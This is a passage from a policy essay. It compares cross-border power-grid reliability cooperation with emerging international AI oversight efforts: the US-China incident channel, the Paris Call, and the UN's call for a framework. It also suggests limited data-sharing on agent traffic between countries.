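The grid is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between countries. Ontario lost power in 1965 and 2003, and Canadian and American officials investigated the second blackout together. Québec passed its own reliability law in 2006, the year FERC designated NERC. NERC now writes standards for use on both sides of the border, and each government decides how to make them binding. Google proposes a similar arrangement for AI models, in which countries would accept one another's safety checks. But Canada and the United States are close allies whose networks are physically connected, so each could see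 that it needed the other.

China and the United States have taken a smaller step. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help with attribution if an American official could use it at 9:40 to ask whether a Chinese provider had just changed its model. That would require someone with access to the provider to be on duty and both governments to count cancelled orders as an incident. After the two presidents met again in November, Trump spoke of a need for joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

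The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to sharing data. The six countries and ten companies that signed it on 9 November promise to alert one another to serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, and the text sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A coordinator that relied on those alerts would hear nothing from Google about agents on Gemini, and an alert that arrived the next day would be too late for the suppliers.

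On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Judging by the power grid's history, a year is far too short to agree on binding orders and fines. It may be long enough to agree on what counts as a serious incident, whom to call if one happens at night, and which figures to exchange.

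Governments could share much less with each other than a domestic coordinator would need. Neighboring grid operators need to know only the flows on the lines connecting their grids, not what each other's customers are doing. Similarly, countries could exchange only the number of requests that agents in one send to services in the other. The receiving country can count much of this traffic itself, so it would not have to rely only on its neighbor's figures.
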